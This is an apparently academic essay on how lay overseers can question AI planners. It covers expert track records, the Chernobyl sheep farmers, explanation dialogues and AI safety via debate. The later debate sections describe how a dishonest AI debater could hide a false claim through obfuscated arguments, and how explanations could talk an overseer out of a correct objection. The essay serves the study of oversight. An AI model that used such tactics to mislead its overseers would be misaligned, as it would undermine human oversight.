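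An AI planner should be easier to assess in this way than a human consultant, because testers can run it on hundreds of past problems. If 50 plans in a row succeeded, the testers could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 6% of plans of that kind would fail. But it is hard to decide which plans are of the same kind. Fifty good pump maintenance schedules are weak evidence that a plan to change disinfectant will work. The developer may also have replaced the model since the test.

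A planner's track record is a reliable guide only if someone notices the failures. Residents can't see or taste lead in their water, so a planner could earn an excellent record even if its changes to the water supply had released lead. People who didn't think of lead when they approved a plan may not think to check for it when they judge the result.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) argues that philosophers should give up on Goldman's problem, and expresses doubt that novices can reliably reach better justified judgments in such cases. Goldman himself calls his conclusion mixed. Most of this evidence is also about the planner in general, which limits its use to an overseer. Knowing that 10% of a planner's plans are faulty can help the council member decide whether to use the planner at all, or how much outside checking to pay for, but it doesn't help her find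 the faulty plans. To object more often to faulty plans than to sound ones, she needs evidence that differs from plan to plan.

### What the sheep farmers knew

Some of that evidence may come from what she already knows. The best-known case is in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (Wynne, 1992), which is based on interviews with hill farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. In May 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl reactor accident on the British uplands. Scientists and politicians dismissed the effects as negligible. On 20 June, the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in several areas, with assurances that the ban would last about three weeks. It then extended the ban indefinitely for a smaller area. Wynne reports that more than 4,000 British farms were under restriction, while a later account, *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers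 in the UK*, gives about 9,000 farms and over 4 million sheep.

The forecast failed because the scientists had relied on observations of alkaline clay soils, which bind caesium chemically and keep it out of plants. The fells have acid peat, in which caesium stays available to roots, so the grass kept taking it up and the sheep kept eating it. Some ecologists later told Wynne that they had known the contamination would last and had warned the government.

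The farmers' successful objections concerned sheep. To test whether the mineral bentonite would reduce contamination, scientists spread it on plots of fell and kept sheep there behind fences. The farmers said that sheep used to roaming open fells would lose condition when fenced in and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them and later quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given. Officials also advised farmers to keep lambs longer on the cleaner valley grass. Hill farms are always short of valley grass, and one farmer said his would be "reduced to a desert in days".

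In both cases the farmers found a false assumption about what an action would do, without knowing any radiochemistry. Their objections had little effect because nobody had to answer them. Something similar seems to have happened in the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic. A local interviewee in *The Health and Social Consequences of the 2001 Foot and Mouth Epidemic* recalled officials searching by helicopter in May for half a million sheep that weren't there. The officials were using June figures from two years earlier, when that year's lambs were still on the farms, and they wouldn't listen to anyone who pointed this out.

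The farmers were less reliable when they had to judge the scientists. Many suspected that the caesium came from Sellafield, a nearby nuclear site that had a reactor fire in 1957. Scientists replied that the ratio of two caesium isotopes clearly identified Chernobyl, since it was about two to one in fresh Chernobyl fallout and about ten to one in older material from Sellafield. They later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl and the rest from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers had good reasons to distrust the scientists' certainty, including the secrecy about the fire and the recent failed forecasts. But they couldn't tell from these how much of the caesium came from each source, and farmers who blamed Sellafield for all of it were also wrong.

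Wynne wanted to explain why people trust or distrust scientists, and he didn't count how often the farmers' objections were right. He also chose a case in which official advice had failed badly. His study therefore shows that laypeople can catch mistakes that experts miss, but it doesn't show that they object more to bad advice than to good. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a critical Times Higher Education review of a book modeled on Wynne's study, found it unsurprising that local people struggled with the science and distrusted experts.

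In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans raise a different objection. They describe the farmers as experts without certificates rather than laypeople. They distinguish contributory expertise, which is enough to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, which is enough to discuss that work competently with those who do it. On this view, the farmers had contributory expertise in hill farming, so their success is no reason to think the general public could have done as well.

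Collins later tested interactional expertise on himself. After spending years among physicists who study gravitational waves, he answered a set of questions about their field. Nine researchers compared his answers with a physicist's. Seven couldn't tell which were which, and two thought Collins was the physicist. He still couldn't have done their research. A language model can also discuss water treatment without having run a plant, so a council member shouldn't infer from a good conversation that the model can plan one.

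Wynne and the science-policy scholar Sheila Jasanoff replied to Collins and Evans in 2003, objecting mainly that sorting people by who can answer a technical question takes the question for granted. In Cumbria, the scientists wanted to know when contamination would fall below the limit, while the farmers also needed to know whether their flocks would survive until then. Collins and Evans have a point that more public involvement doesn't make technical answers more accurate. But a council member needs no certificate to insist that the plan consider the pipes inside people's houses as well as those the utility owns.

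### Overrated understanding

Local knowledge is only useful if people can tell where it stops. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported twelve studies of how well people think they understand everyday devices and natural phenomena. In the first, 16 Yale graduate students rated their understanding of devices such as zips and flush toilets on a seven-point scale. Their ratings fell after they wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it was much stronger for causal explanations than for facts, procedures or stories. This is a problem for anyone reviewing a plan, because plans depend on causal claims.

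Later studies used public policies, which are closer to plans. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013), Philip Fernbach and colleagues asked people to explain how policies such as a cap-and-trade scheme for carbon emissions would work. People then rated their understanding lower and took more moderate positions. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated two of the experiments in 2021, with samples of 306, 405 and 343 people. Ratings of understanding fell again, but positions didn't become more moderate.

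An overseer who tries to explain a plan will probably become less sure that she understands it, but she may well vote the same way. Her loss of confidence also may not show her where the gap in her understanding is. In three preregistered experiments, Ethan Meyers and colleagues (2023) found that people who tried to explain one thing, such as how a zip works, also reported knowing less about unrelated things, such as how snow forms. The written explanation may be more useful. If a council member explaining a water treatment plan writes "the ammonia joins the chlorine, and then the water goes through the pipes", someone who knows about pipes can point to the part she has skipped.

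### Giving reviewers something to check

Some evidence takes patience to assess, but no expertise. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) tested whether an AI system could help inexperienced reviewers by pointing them to such evidence. A default judgment is a court's ruling for one side when the other doesn't respond. The Superior Court of Los Angeles receives up to 30,000 requests for default judgments in debt cases each year, and its attorneys spend about four minutes on each. In an audit of 188 cases where the court had granted a default judgment, 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment altogether.

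The assistant, built on the language model GPT-4.1, searched each case file, recommended whether the case met each legal requirement and cited quotations or tables as evidence. A program discarded any cited passages it couldn't find in the file. The researchers recruited 66 law students new to the task, trained them for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each.

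| Requirement | Students alone | Students with assistant | Assistant alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment is proven and within the time limit | 78% | 88% | 87% |
| Evidence supports the balance owed | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| Evidence supports the debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| Evidence shows who has owned the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% |
| Debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% |
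| File contains a valid sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% |
| Request matches the original complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% |

With the assistant, students' average accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%, and they were 25.9% faster on the average requirement. But the assistant alone averaged about 93%, so students could have gotten most of the improvement by accepting every recommendation. Students working with the assistant were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

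Students with the assistant were better at telling good cases from bad ones, which accuracy alone does not fully show, although the number of defects is small. Among cases with a defect serious enough to prevent judgment, they rejected 9 of 11, compared with 8 of 11 for students alone, and they wrongly rejected 9% of valid cases instead of 18%. Among errors that should have reduced the amount awarded, they caught 17 of 18 instead of 11, with only slightly more wrongful rejections (9% instead of 7%).

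Students caught most of the assistant's wrong recommendations, but for each requirement they accepted a few in cases that unaided students had judged correctly. Worledge and colleagues had chosen citations because earlier studies found that explanations could make people rely more on wrong advice, while evidence they could check made them rely on it less. Their experiment can't separate the two effects because no group saw recommendations without citations.

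The task also suited non-experts unusually well. Lawyers and court staff had already turned the law into a checklist, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the majority verdict of trained law students who had applied that checklist. Almost everything a reviewer needed was in the file, which averaged about 55 pages. The water plan has no such file. But a water chemist could write a checklist for changing disinfectants, and one item might require a corrosion test on pipes taken from the town. If the test was missing, the council member could see that and refuse to approve the switch, but she would still need someone else to judge whether a completed test was any good.

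## Dialogues in which a person questions the planner

Critical questions give the council member something to ask when nobody has written a checklist, but the result depends on how the planner responds. *Arguing About Plans* (Ferguson and Allen, 1994) describes an ambitious kind of dialogue in which several participants develop a plan together, and each must be able to suggest part of the plan, accept someone else's suggestion, criticise the plan and revise it. Ferguson and Allen therefore represented plans as defeasible arguments, which new information can defeat. On this approach, the dialysis clinic would count against the argument for switching to chloramine, and the participants could revise the plan. Much of the later research aims more narrowly to explain a finished plan to someone who finds it puzzling.

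### Asking why the plan isn't different

Someone who asks "why?" about a plan often has an alternative in mind. The council member might ask why the town should switch to chloramine instead of building more chlorine stations. Researchers call this a contrastive question and the alternative a *foil*. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, answer such questions by planning again:

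1. The system turns the question into a constraint. Here, the plan must build chlorine stations and must not switch the disinfectant.
2. It adds the constraint to the original planning problem and looks for a new plan.
3. It compares the new plan with the original.

Suppose the original plan costs £600,000 and the new one £1.4 million. The council member now knows what her alternative would cost, at least by the planner's figures. If the new plan had instead been cheaper, perhaps because the planner had stopped searching too early, she would have improved the decision without knowing any chemistry.

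The system may also find no plan. In the simplified water plan, the goal was for the town to use chloramine, and chlorine stations can't achieve that. The council member might conclude that the stations wouldn't work, when someone had written the goal in a way that ruled them out. If the goal were safe water at every tap, the system could compare the two options.

A constraint can only narrow down the plans that the planner's model already allows. The council member can insist on chlorine stations if the model includes an action for building them, but she can't insist that the utility warn the clinic, because the clinic isn't in the model.

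*Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* (Winikoff, 2026) tested how people respond to contrastive answers. A BDI (belief, desire, intention) agent is a program that chooses actions by applying programmer-written rules to its current beliefs and goals. It can answer a contrastive question without planning again, by giving only the reasons that bear on the choice between its action and the alternative the person asked about.

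In Winikoff's example, an agent whose goal is to get coffee picks up its own staff card to use the office kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague who has coffee in her office is out and that the agent ranks kitchen coffee above coffee from a shop. If someone asks why it took its own card instead of a colleague's, the answer includes only two of the six parts, that its own card was available and that it ranks using that card above borrowing one. In simulations, answers to contrastive questions like this one stayed about the same length even as the full explanations grew longer.

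In the human study, Winikoff analysed responses from 104 people who had seen full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. They read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. On a five-point scale, median trust in the robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones (p = 0.009). For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17 (p = 0.04). But neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who saw full explanations were less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who saw none.

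When participants compared contrastive and full explanations directly, they preferred contrastive ones in two scenarios and full ones in another two, with no significant preference in the rest. In one scenario where they preferred the full explanation, the contrastive one explained why the robot had turned the pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, so it left out the fact that the pancake was ready to turn. Winikoff's plausible explanation for the preference is that this didn't help people who were wondering about the timing. Winikoff recommends letting people name the foil themselves. This also matters for an overseer, because a system that chooses the foil also chooses which of its reasons she sees.

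The study measured trust, confidence and people's own ratings of their understanding. Winikoff describes the systems as trustworthy, so more trust was appropriate, but participants didn't have to tell good decisions from bad ones. If contrastive answers raised trust in sound and faulty plans equally, an overseer would approve more plans without getting better at telling which were faulty. Winikoff cites a study of self-driving cars that comes closer to testing whether people can find faults. People given contrastive explanations understood the car no better than those given ordinary "why" explanations, but they were better at assigning responsibility for a collision or near miss.

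### Changing the person's model

A plan that is the best one in the planner's domain model can still look foolish to someone who pictures the world differently. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) objected that earlier systems explained plans only in terms of the system's own model, and called this kind of explanation a soliloquy. They proposed that the system instead suggest changes to the person's model until its plan is the best one there too.

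Let *M*ᴿ be the planner's model, *M*ᴴ the person's model and *π* the planner's plan. An explanation *ε* is a set of changes to *M*ᴴ such that

cost of *π* in (*M*ᴴ + *ε*) = lowest cost of any plan in (*M*ᴴ + *ε*)

The planner usually looks for the explanation that makes the fewest changes to the person's model. According to *Online Explanation Generation for Human-Robot Teaming* (2019), anything an explanation adds to that model must come from the planner's own model. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on planning systems that work with people, describes finding an explanation as a search through the information the system could give the person.

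Suppose the council member and the planner both think that switching to chloramine would cost £600,000, but they disagree about the chlorine stations:

| | Her model | Planner's model |
|---|---|---|
| Stations needed | 2 | 4 |
| Cost of each station | £250,000 | £350,000 |
| Total cost of stations | £500,000 | £1,400,000 |
| Cost of switching | £600,000 | £600,000 |

In her model, the stations are cheaper, so the plan to switch makes no sense. If the planner tells her that the town needs four stations, her estimate for them rises to £1 million and switching becomes the cheaper option. If it instead tells her that each station costs £350,000, her estimate rises to £700,000, which is also enough. Each explanation makes one change, so they are equally good by the definition.

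*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey, notes that the smallest explanation isn't always unique and that people value equivalent explanations differently. To contest the plan, the council member could check the price by calling a supplier, but she would need an engineer to check how many stations the town needs. A planner that only counts changes might just as easily give her the explanation she can't check herself.

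Either explanation gives her a good place to start an objection, because it tells her about one assumption on which she and the planner disagree, but it leaves her unaware of the other. The definition also doesn't require the planner's assumption to be true. If two stations at £250,000 each would in fact be enough, telling her otherwise would still count as an explanation, and she might give up a correct objection.

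Suppose the council member's model includes a rule that the clinic must have new filters before the switch. The plan doesn't provide any, so in her model it can't go ahead. The planner could make the plan work in her model by removing the rule, but that would delete the one useful fact she had and the planner lacked. Removing the rule would make sense only if the planner's model were complete.

### Arguing with the planner

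Most versions of model reconciliation have two further limitations, according to Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues*. The system needs to know the person's model in advance, and it gives a single explanation with no chance to reply. Their alternative, DR-Arg, is a dialogue with four moves:

- **Query:** the person asks for an argument for a claim.
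- **Support:** the system gives one.
- **Refute:** either side gives a counterargument.
- **Understand:** either side acknowledges the other when it has no other move available.

An argument here is a set of consistent premises that logically imply a claim, with no premise to spare. Two arguments are counterarguments to each other if their premises can't all be true together. With Γ₁ and Γ₂ as the two sets of premises and ⊥ as a contradiction, the condition is

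Γ₁ ∪ Γ₂ ⊨ ⊥

Suppose the plan has the ammonia feed working in time, and the council member asks whether the switch can go ahead in March. The planner says it can because the feed will be working, staff will be trained, and nothing else is necessary. She objects that some customers can't safely use the new water and that the switch must wait until they can. The planner replies that every customer is a home or a shop, and that all homes and shops can use the new water.

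She then questions whether every customer is a home or a shop. The planner supports the claim by pointing to the customer register, which lists only homes and shops and which it assumes is complete. She refutes this by pointing out that the clinic is a customer but isn't in the register. The planner has no counterargument, so it makes the "understand" move. She has nothing to add and does the same, which ends the dialogue.

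The planner's model hasn't changed and the plan still ignores the clinic, even though the council member seems to have won. A DR-Arg dialogue updates only a set of statements representing what the person thinks the planner knows. The update adds the planner's premises to this set and removes whatever contradicts them. Vasileiou and colleagues give an abstract example with the same nine moves, in which the person's last objection also goes unanswered. The update then deletes the rule behind that objection and adds the premise the objection attacked.

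Vasileiou and colleagues prove that every DR-Arg dialogue ends and succeeds. A dialogue succeeds if the planner's claims follow from the person's updated set of statements, so the exchange about the clinic would count as a success.

The set represents what she thinks the planner knows, which may differ from what she believes about the town. She can learn that the planner assumes a complete register and still be certain that the register is wrong, so the final move is "understand" and not "agree". The dialogue may give her good grounds for an objection, but none of the four moves requires anyone to correct the planner's model.

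The user study had 97 participants, all with at least an undergraduate degree. Their task was to find out why a home robot called Roomie was disconnected from the internet, not to review a plan. The story involved an outdated app, an expired licence and a low battery. One group read a single explanation generated by a model reconciliation program. The other could choose from four prepared questions and stop at any point. Everyone then answered four multiple-choice questions about Roomie's problems.

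| Group | People | Comprehension (out of 4) | Satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single explanation | 49 | 0.30 | 2.94 |
| Dialogue, everyone | 48 | 2.60 | 3.57 |
| Dialogue, one question only | 11 | 1.18 | 3.09 |
| Dialogue, more than one question | 37 | 3.02 | 3.74 |

The difference between 0.30 and 2.60 is very large, but partly because the first group did so badly. Each question had four possible answers, so people who guessed would have averaged 1.0. The single explanation probably steered people towards particular wrong answers, which makes it a weak baseline. The difference between people who asked one question and those who asked more is also hard to interpret, because participants chose how many questions to ask, and the more conscientious ones may have both asked more and answered more carefully.

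Participants also did not have to decide what to ask, because researchers who already knew what was wrong with Roomie had written the questions. An overseer, by contrast, has to come up with questions about a plan whose faults nobody has found.

The study's main limitation as evidence about contesting plans is that it tested whether people understood Roomie's account, which was correct. If the robot had wrongly given its battery as the cause, a participant who understood the account perfectly would have repeated the mistake. Testing whether people can find faults would require some false accounts. Experiments on consultancy, in which an AI system argues for an assigned answer whether or not it is right, come closer to such a test.

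### Changing the planner's model

Model reconciliation and DR-Arg both bring the person's model closer to the planner's. In their computer simulations, Vasileiou and colleagues measured understanding by how similar the person's set of statements had become to the planner's. Changing the person's model is appropriate when the person is mistaken, but when the council member knows about the clinic and it is missing from the planner's model, the planner's model needs to change.

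*Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2024) presents a system that learns from the person, but only about her beliefs. It assigns a probability to each set of beliefs she might hold and revises these probabilities after every argument. If the council member said she was 90% certain of her argument about the clinic, the system would set the probability that she believes it to 90%. That might help it choose better explanations for her, but it wouldn't change its description of the town.

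*Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2022) treats the two sides more equally. Each participant has an account of what a BDI agent did at each moment, which rules it applied and what it believed. One begins by asking why an action did or didn't happen. They then work backwards from the action to the rule that produced it, the beliefs that triggered the rule, and the earlier rules or observations that led to those beliefs. At each step, one side can accept or challenge what the other says.

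In one of Dennis and Oren's examples, a robot stops at a waypoint instead of continuing to its destination. The person's and the robot's accounts agree that the robot was at the waypoint and had the goal of moving on, but differ over whether the terrain was still safe. The dialogue ends when the robot reports observing that it was no longer safe. Dennis and Oren prove that if two accounts disagree about an action, some dialogue of this kind will trace the disagreement to a difference in rules, priorities or observations.

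Such a dialogue could help the council member work out what kind of mistake the planner has made. She might ask why the plan doesn't warn the clinic before the switch. When the planner asks why it should, she gives her rule, which is to warn any dialysis clinic that receives the water. If the planner has no such rule, the dialogue ends and someone needs to add one. If it has the rule, the dialogue continues to the facts that would trigger it, and she discovers that the planner has no record of a clinic. Adding the clinic to its description of the town would correct this plan and later ones.

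Dennis and Oren don't cover how participants should revise their beliefs. They also assume that if one participant is the system that carried out the actions, its account is correct, so anyone who disagrees with it is mistaken. That is reasonable for questions about what the system did, but an accurate record can still contain a false claim about the world. A robot's log can correctly record an observation of unsafe terrain that came from a faulty sensor. Similarly, the planner's records can show that its model contained no clinic even if the town has one.

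Dennis and Oren also have not shown that people can use the method. Two programs, one labelled "human", produced the sample dialogues, and the researchers picked the printed examples from many more because they made intuitive sense. The method assumes that participants never forget a belief or misapply a rule.

Leofante and colleagues' scheme for contestable AI adds the missing step by requiring that a successful objection lead to redress. In the DR-Arg exchange, redress could begin when the planner fails to answer the point about the clinic. The system would mark the completeness of the customer register as disputed, and the switch couldn't go ahead until someone had checked it, which would take one telephone call. The utility would then add the clinic to the planner's model and ask for a new plan.

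Letting every unanswered objection change the model automatically would be riskier. The council member might insist that two chlorine stations would be enough, and a planner with no information about the pipes could not refute her. The risk is greater when a language model writes the plan, because it can produce a new draft around almost any sentence she types, true or false. Checking the disputed premise first would let her correct the planner's error about the clinic without introducing one about the stations. None of these researchers tested such a procedure with people.

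### Language models as go-betweens

Planning software needs questions in a formal language, which few council members can write. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) use language models to translate a person's questions into that language and the answers back into ordinary prose. Conventional software still makes the plans and works out the explanations.

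The explanations are about goals that conflict. Suppose the council has four goals for the water plan:

- finish before the summer
- test the pipes for six months before the switch
- stay within the budget
- build back-up chlorine stations

Suppose also that there isn't enough time for both of the first two goals, or enough money for both of the last two. The software looks for minimal conflicts, which are sets of goals that no plan can achieve together, but that could all be achieved if the council dropped any one of them. Here, the first two goals form one conflict and the last two form another. It also looks for minimal corrections, which are sets of goals the council could drop to make the rest achievable, without dropping any unnecessarily. The council has to drop one goal from each pair, so there are four minimal corrections.

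If the current plan finishes before the summer and the council member asks how the town could test the pipes first, the system replies that the town would have to give up the summer deadline. She can then decide whether the tests are worth the delay. This is a good use of a non-expert's judgment, because the system works out what is possible and leaves her to decide what matters most.

Fouilhé and colleagues tested the system with 131 lay users, who had to plan a family's afternoon. Participants had 15 minutes to choose from 19 goals, each worth points, and get the highest total they could without combining goals that conflicted. There were 224 conflicts, and the best possible total was 27. One group of 66 people typed questions in their own words or picked suggested ones, and language models translated between them and the planner. The other 65 chose from a fixed list of question types and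 received answers built from templates.

The average scores were 20.8 with the language models and 20.5 with the fixed list, which isn't a statistically significant difference. Ten people in the first group and nine in the second reached the maximum. People who used the language models still rated the explanations significantly more helpful. In that group, those who asked more questions tended to score higher (r = 0.33), but again people had chosen how much to ask. The study had no group without explanations because an earlier experiment had found that explanations of goal conflicts were better than none.

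The researchers checked 100 of the users' questions and found that the language model had interpreted 91 correctly. Most of the errors seem to have led to at most one extra question from the user. But the researchers didn't check whether the language model had accurately summarised the software's answers. Errors in these summaries may matter more to an overseer, because she can often tell from the reply that the system misinterpreted her question, but a fluent summary that leaves out one of the conflicting goals would look just like a correct one.

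Users of the full system can add goals and change which ones the plan must satisfy, but they can't change the list of possible actions or the description of the starting situation. In the experiment, participants also couldn't add goals or see the plans themselves. Their scores show how well they got what they wanted from a model they couldn't correct. The council member could use such a system to put testing ahead of speed, but not to add the clinic to the planner's description of the town.

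In a pilot study, lay users often struggled to think of questions and asked only a narrow range. Fouilhé and colleagues therefore had a language model suggest some, and 62% of the 1,679 questions users asked in the main study came from these suggestions. The model based them on the goals already in the system, the current plan and the conversation so far. If pipe tests were among the goals, a suggestion might prompt the council member to ask what the tests would delay, but the model would be unlikely to suggest a question about lead if nobody had thought of it.

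## Debates between two AI systems before a human judge

Lay users who struggle to think of questions could leave the questioning to a second AI system. In a debate, one system defends an answer or a plan, another attacks it, and a person decides which wins. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train AI systems for tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes follow-up research at OpenAI in 2019, which looked for ways for non-experts to get correct answers from experts.

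### The rules

The basic game has four steps:

1. Two AI systems see the same question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks the system that said the most useful true thing.

One system's win is the other's loss, so each should gain by exposing the other's mistakes. In Irving and colleagues' example, someone asks where to go on holiday. One system says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side doesn't expect another statement to change the judge's mind.

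The judge hears only one line of argument, though there may be thousands of relevant facts about the two places. If the first system had responded to Bali by switching to Hawaii, it should have lost, because Bali was already a good enough answer to Alaska. Two strong debaters should each choose their best line, so one exchange gives some evidence about the arguments they left out. Similarly, an amateur can estimate which of two professional Go players is better by watching one game between them.

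The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues think only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting.

In their proposal, the judge's verdicts serve as rewards during training, and the trained system then answers questions without a debate. These verdicts can be useful if they are right often enough that honesty earns more reward than dishonesty. An overseer deciding whether to approve a particular plan, however, needs a debate about that plan and a correct verdict on it.

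### Narrowing a dispute to one claim

Suppose the water plan contains 64 causal claims and works only if all of them are true. The planner says they are, and the opponent says at least one is false. To spare the council member from checking all 64, the opponent has to say which half of the list contains a false claim. The opponent then picks half of the remaining 32, and so on, until only one claim is left after six rounds.

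Suppose the opponent attacks the claim that the new ammonia feed will work with the town's existing pumps. The council member can call the manufacturer and decide the debate without looking at the other 63 claims. If all 64 claims are true, the opponent will end up attacking a true one and should lose.

Irving and colleagues use the same method to count prime numbers. One system states how many primes there are below a very large number, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the other system says which. They keep halving the range until it contains a single number. The judge only has to add and subtract, then test whether that number is prime.

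Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, gives a more general result. The judge here is a program whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question.

| Statements before the verdict | What the judge can settle | Name of the class |
|---|---|---|
| None | Questions the judge can answer alone | P |
| One | Questions with an answer the judge can check | NP |
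| Two | Questions where some answer survives every possible reply | Σ₂P |
| A number that grows with the question | Anything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes | PSPACE |

In symbols, the first system should win a debate with two statements if

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

Here *q* is the question, *x* is the first system's statement, *y* is the reply, and *H* equals 1 if the judge rules for the first system. The formula means that the first system can make a statement that wins whatever the second one replies. A longer debate adds more statements to the formula in the same alternating pattern.

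The result shows that a judge with little time could, in principle, settle problems that would take the judge far too long to solve alone. It assumes a judge who never makes mistakes and debaters who have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect practical AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

### How much the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little of a debate the judge needs to read. Their measure, *debate query complexity*, is the smallest number of bits (single yes-or-no values) the judge must read from the question and transcript combined to be sure of the right verdict. It doesn't count how much the debaters write.

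Their main theorem is that debate can efficiently settle exactly those problems for which the number of look-ups grows no faster than the logarithm of the question's length. With logarithmic growth, doubling the length adds only a fixed number of look-ups. For a question a million bits long, they put the number at around 20.

The method behind the theorem is cross-examination. Suppose a calculation consists of 64 elementary steps, each of which combines two bits into one. One debater writes down the result of every step, and the other points to a single step that it says is wrong. The judge reads six bits to find out which step that is, because six bits are enough to number 64 steps. She then reads the result of that step and its two inputs, for a total of nine bits. The general bound for a calculation with *s* steps is

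log₂ *s* + 3

The figure of 20 for a million-bit question is the logarithm of a million. A long calculation may need somewhat more, but even a trillion steps would require only about 43 bits.

A judge who has to answer only a few queries may still find them hard. In the theorem, the judge's last task is to check one logical operation, such as whether "true and false" makes "false". In a debate about the water plan, her last task might be to decide whether chloramine will dissolve the crust in the town's lead pipes, which is also a single yes-or-no question but could take months of laboratory work to answer. The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many queries a judge would need if that power were limited, or if some queries asked for human value judgments.

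### The argument for lay judges

The theory suggests that someone like the council member could reject a bad plan without knowing any chemistry. The argument has four premises:

1. A bad plan contains a false claim that the opponent can find.
2. The opponent gains by exposing it.
3. The judge can decide the final small claim.
4. The rest of the exchange doesn't mislead the judge.

The first premise can fail because a plan can be bad without containing a false statement. The plan that overlooks the dialysis clinic may not mention it. The opponent could respond by asking the planner to commit to a general claim, for example that every customer can safely use the new water. That claim is false, and an opponent that knows about the clinic can show why. If neither system knows about the clinic, the rules of debate can't expose the omission.

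### Faults that nobody can locate

The opponent may also know that a plan contains a false claim but be unable to find it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), and illustrate it with the product of two very large primes. They credit Beth Barnes with identifying the problem in 2020, after it arose in debates between people.

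For some large numbers, a fast test can show that the number isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater can claim that such a number is prime, divide all the smaller numbers into ranges, and say that none of the ranges contains a factor. An honest opponent knows that at least one of these statements is false, but it would have to find a factor to say which one.

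Suppose exactly one of the water plan's 64 claims is false, and neither system can tell which. The opponent then has to guess which half of the remaining claims to attack in each of six rounds, and its chance of guessing right every time is 1 in 64. If the council member instead has an engineer check 10 claims picked at random, she has a 15.6% chance (10/64) of finding the false one. For a 90% chance, the engineer would have to check 58.

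The opponent could still tell the judge that there is a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound plan. If she always believed such warnings, no long plan would pass, and if she never believed them, obfuscated plans would get through. Her objections are useful only if she believes the warnings more often when the plan is faulty, but a debate over a faulty plan may look the same to her as a debate over a sound one.

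One remedy is to make the debaters set out the full argument in steps that a person can judge. Under this requirement, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the side with the correct answer has the higher expected score even when its computing time is limited. But according to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an argument in that form can be too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own version is short.

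### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that the opponent shouldn't have to find the fault at all. It only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. In prover-estimator debate, the planner acts as the prover and the opponent as the estimator:

1. The planner says whether the main claim is true, and the opponent gives a probability that it is.
2. The planner breaks the claim into a few smaller claims that together would settle it.
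3. The opponent gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The planner picks one of them to pursue and says whether the opponent's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. The planner breaks that claim down in turn, and the opponent gives probabilities for the new parts. If these don't fit the probability it gave before, the planner gains points for having called the direction of the error correctly, or loses points for having called it wrongly.
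6. They continue until the claim is small enough for the judge to decide, and her verdict tests the opponent's last probability.

The planner's score in the last round is

*d* × (*v* − *p*)

where *p* is the opponent's probability, and *v* is 1 if the judge finds the claim true and 0 if she finds it false. The planner's call, *d*, is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". Whatever the planner gains, the opponent loses. Earlier rounds work similarly but with lower stakes, and the opponent's newer probabilities take the place of the judge's verdict.

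Suppose the opponent gives a claim a 90% chance of being true and the planner bets that this is too low. The planner gains 0.1 if the claim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. If 90% is correct, the planner's average gain is zero (0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0). The planner can gain on average only if it has information that the opponent's probabilities leave out.

The opponent can beat an obfuscated argument and reject the plan without finding the fault. In a simplified version with a single round, the opponent says that exactly one of the 64 claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so each has a 63 in 64 chance of being true. The planner doesn't know which claim is false either, so it can't expect to gain by betting against any of these probabilities.

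A dishonest opponent can do the same to a sound plan. If all 64 claims are true, an opponent who says that exactly one is false is wrong about the plan, but its probability for each claim is off by only 1/64. The planner therefore gains almost nothing by showing that the opponent is wrong about one claim.

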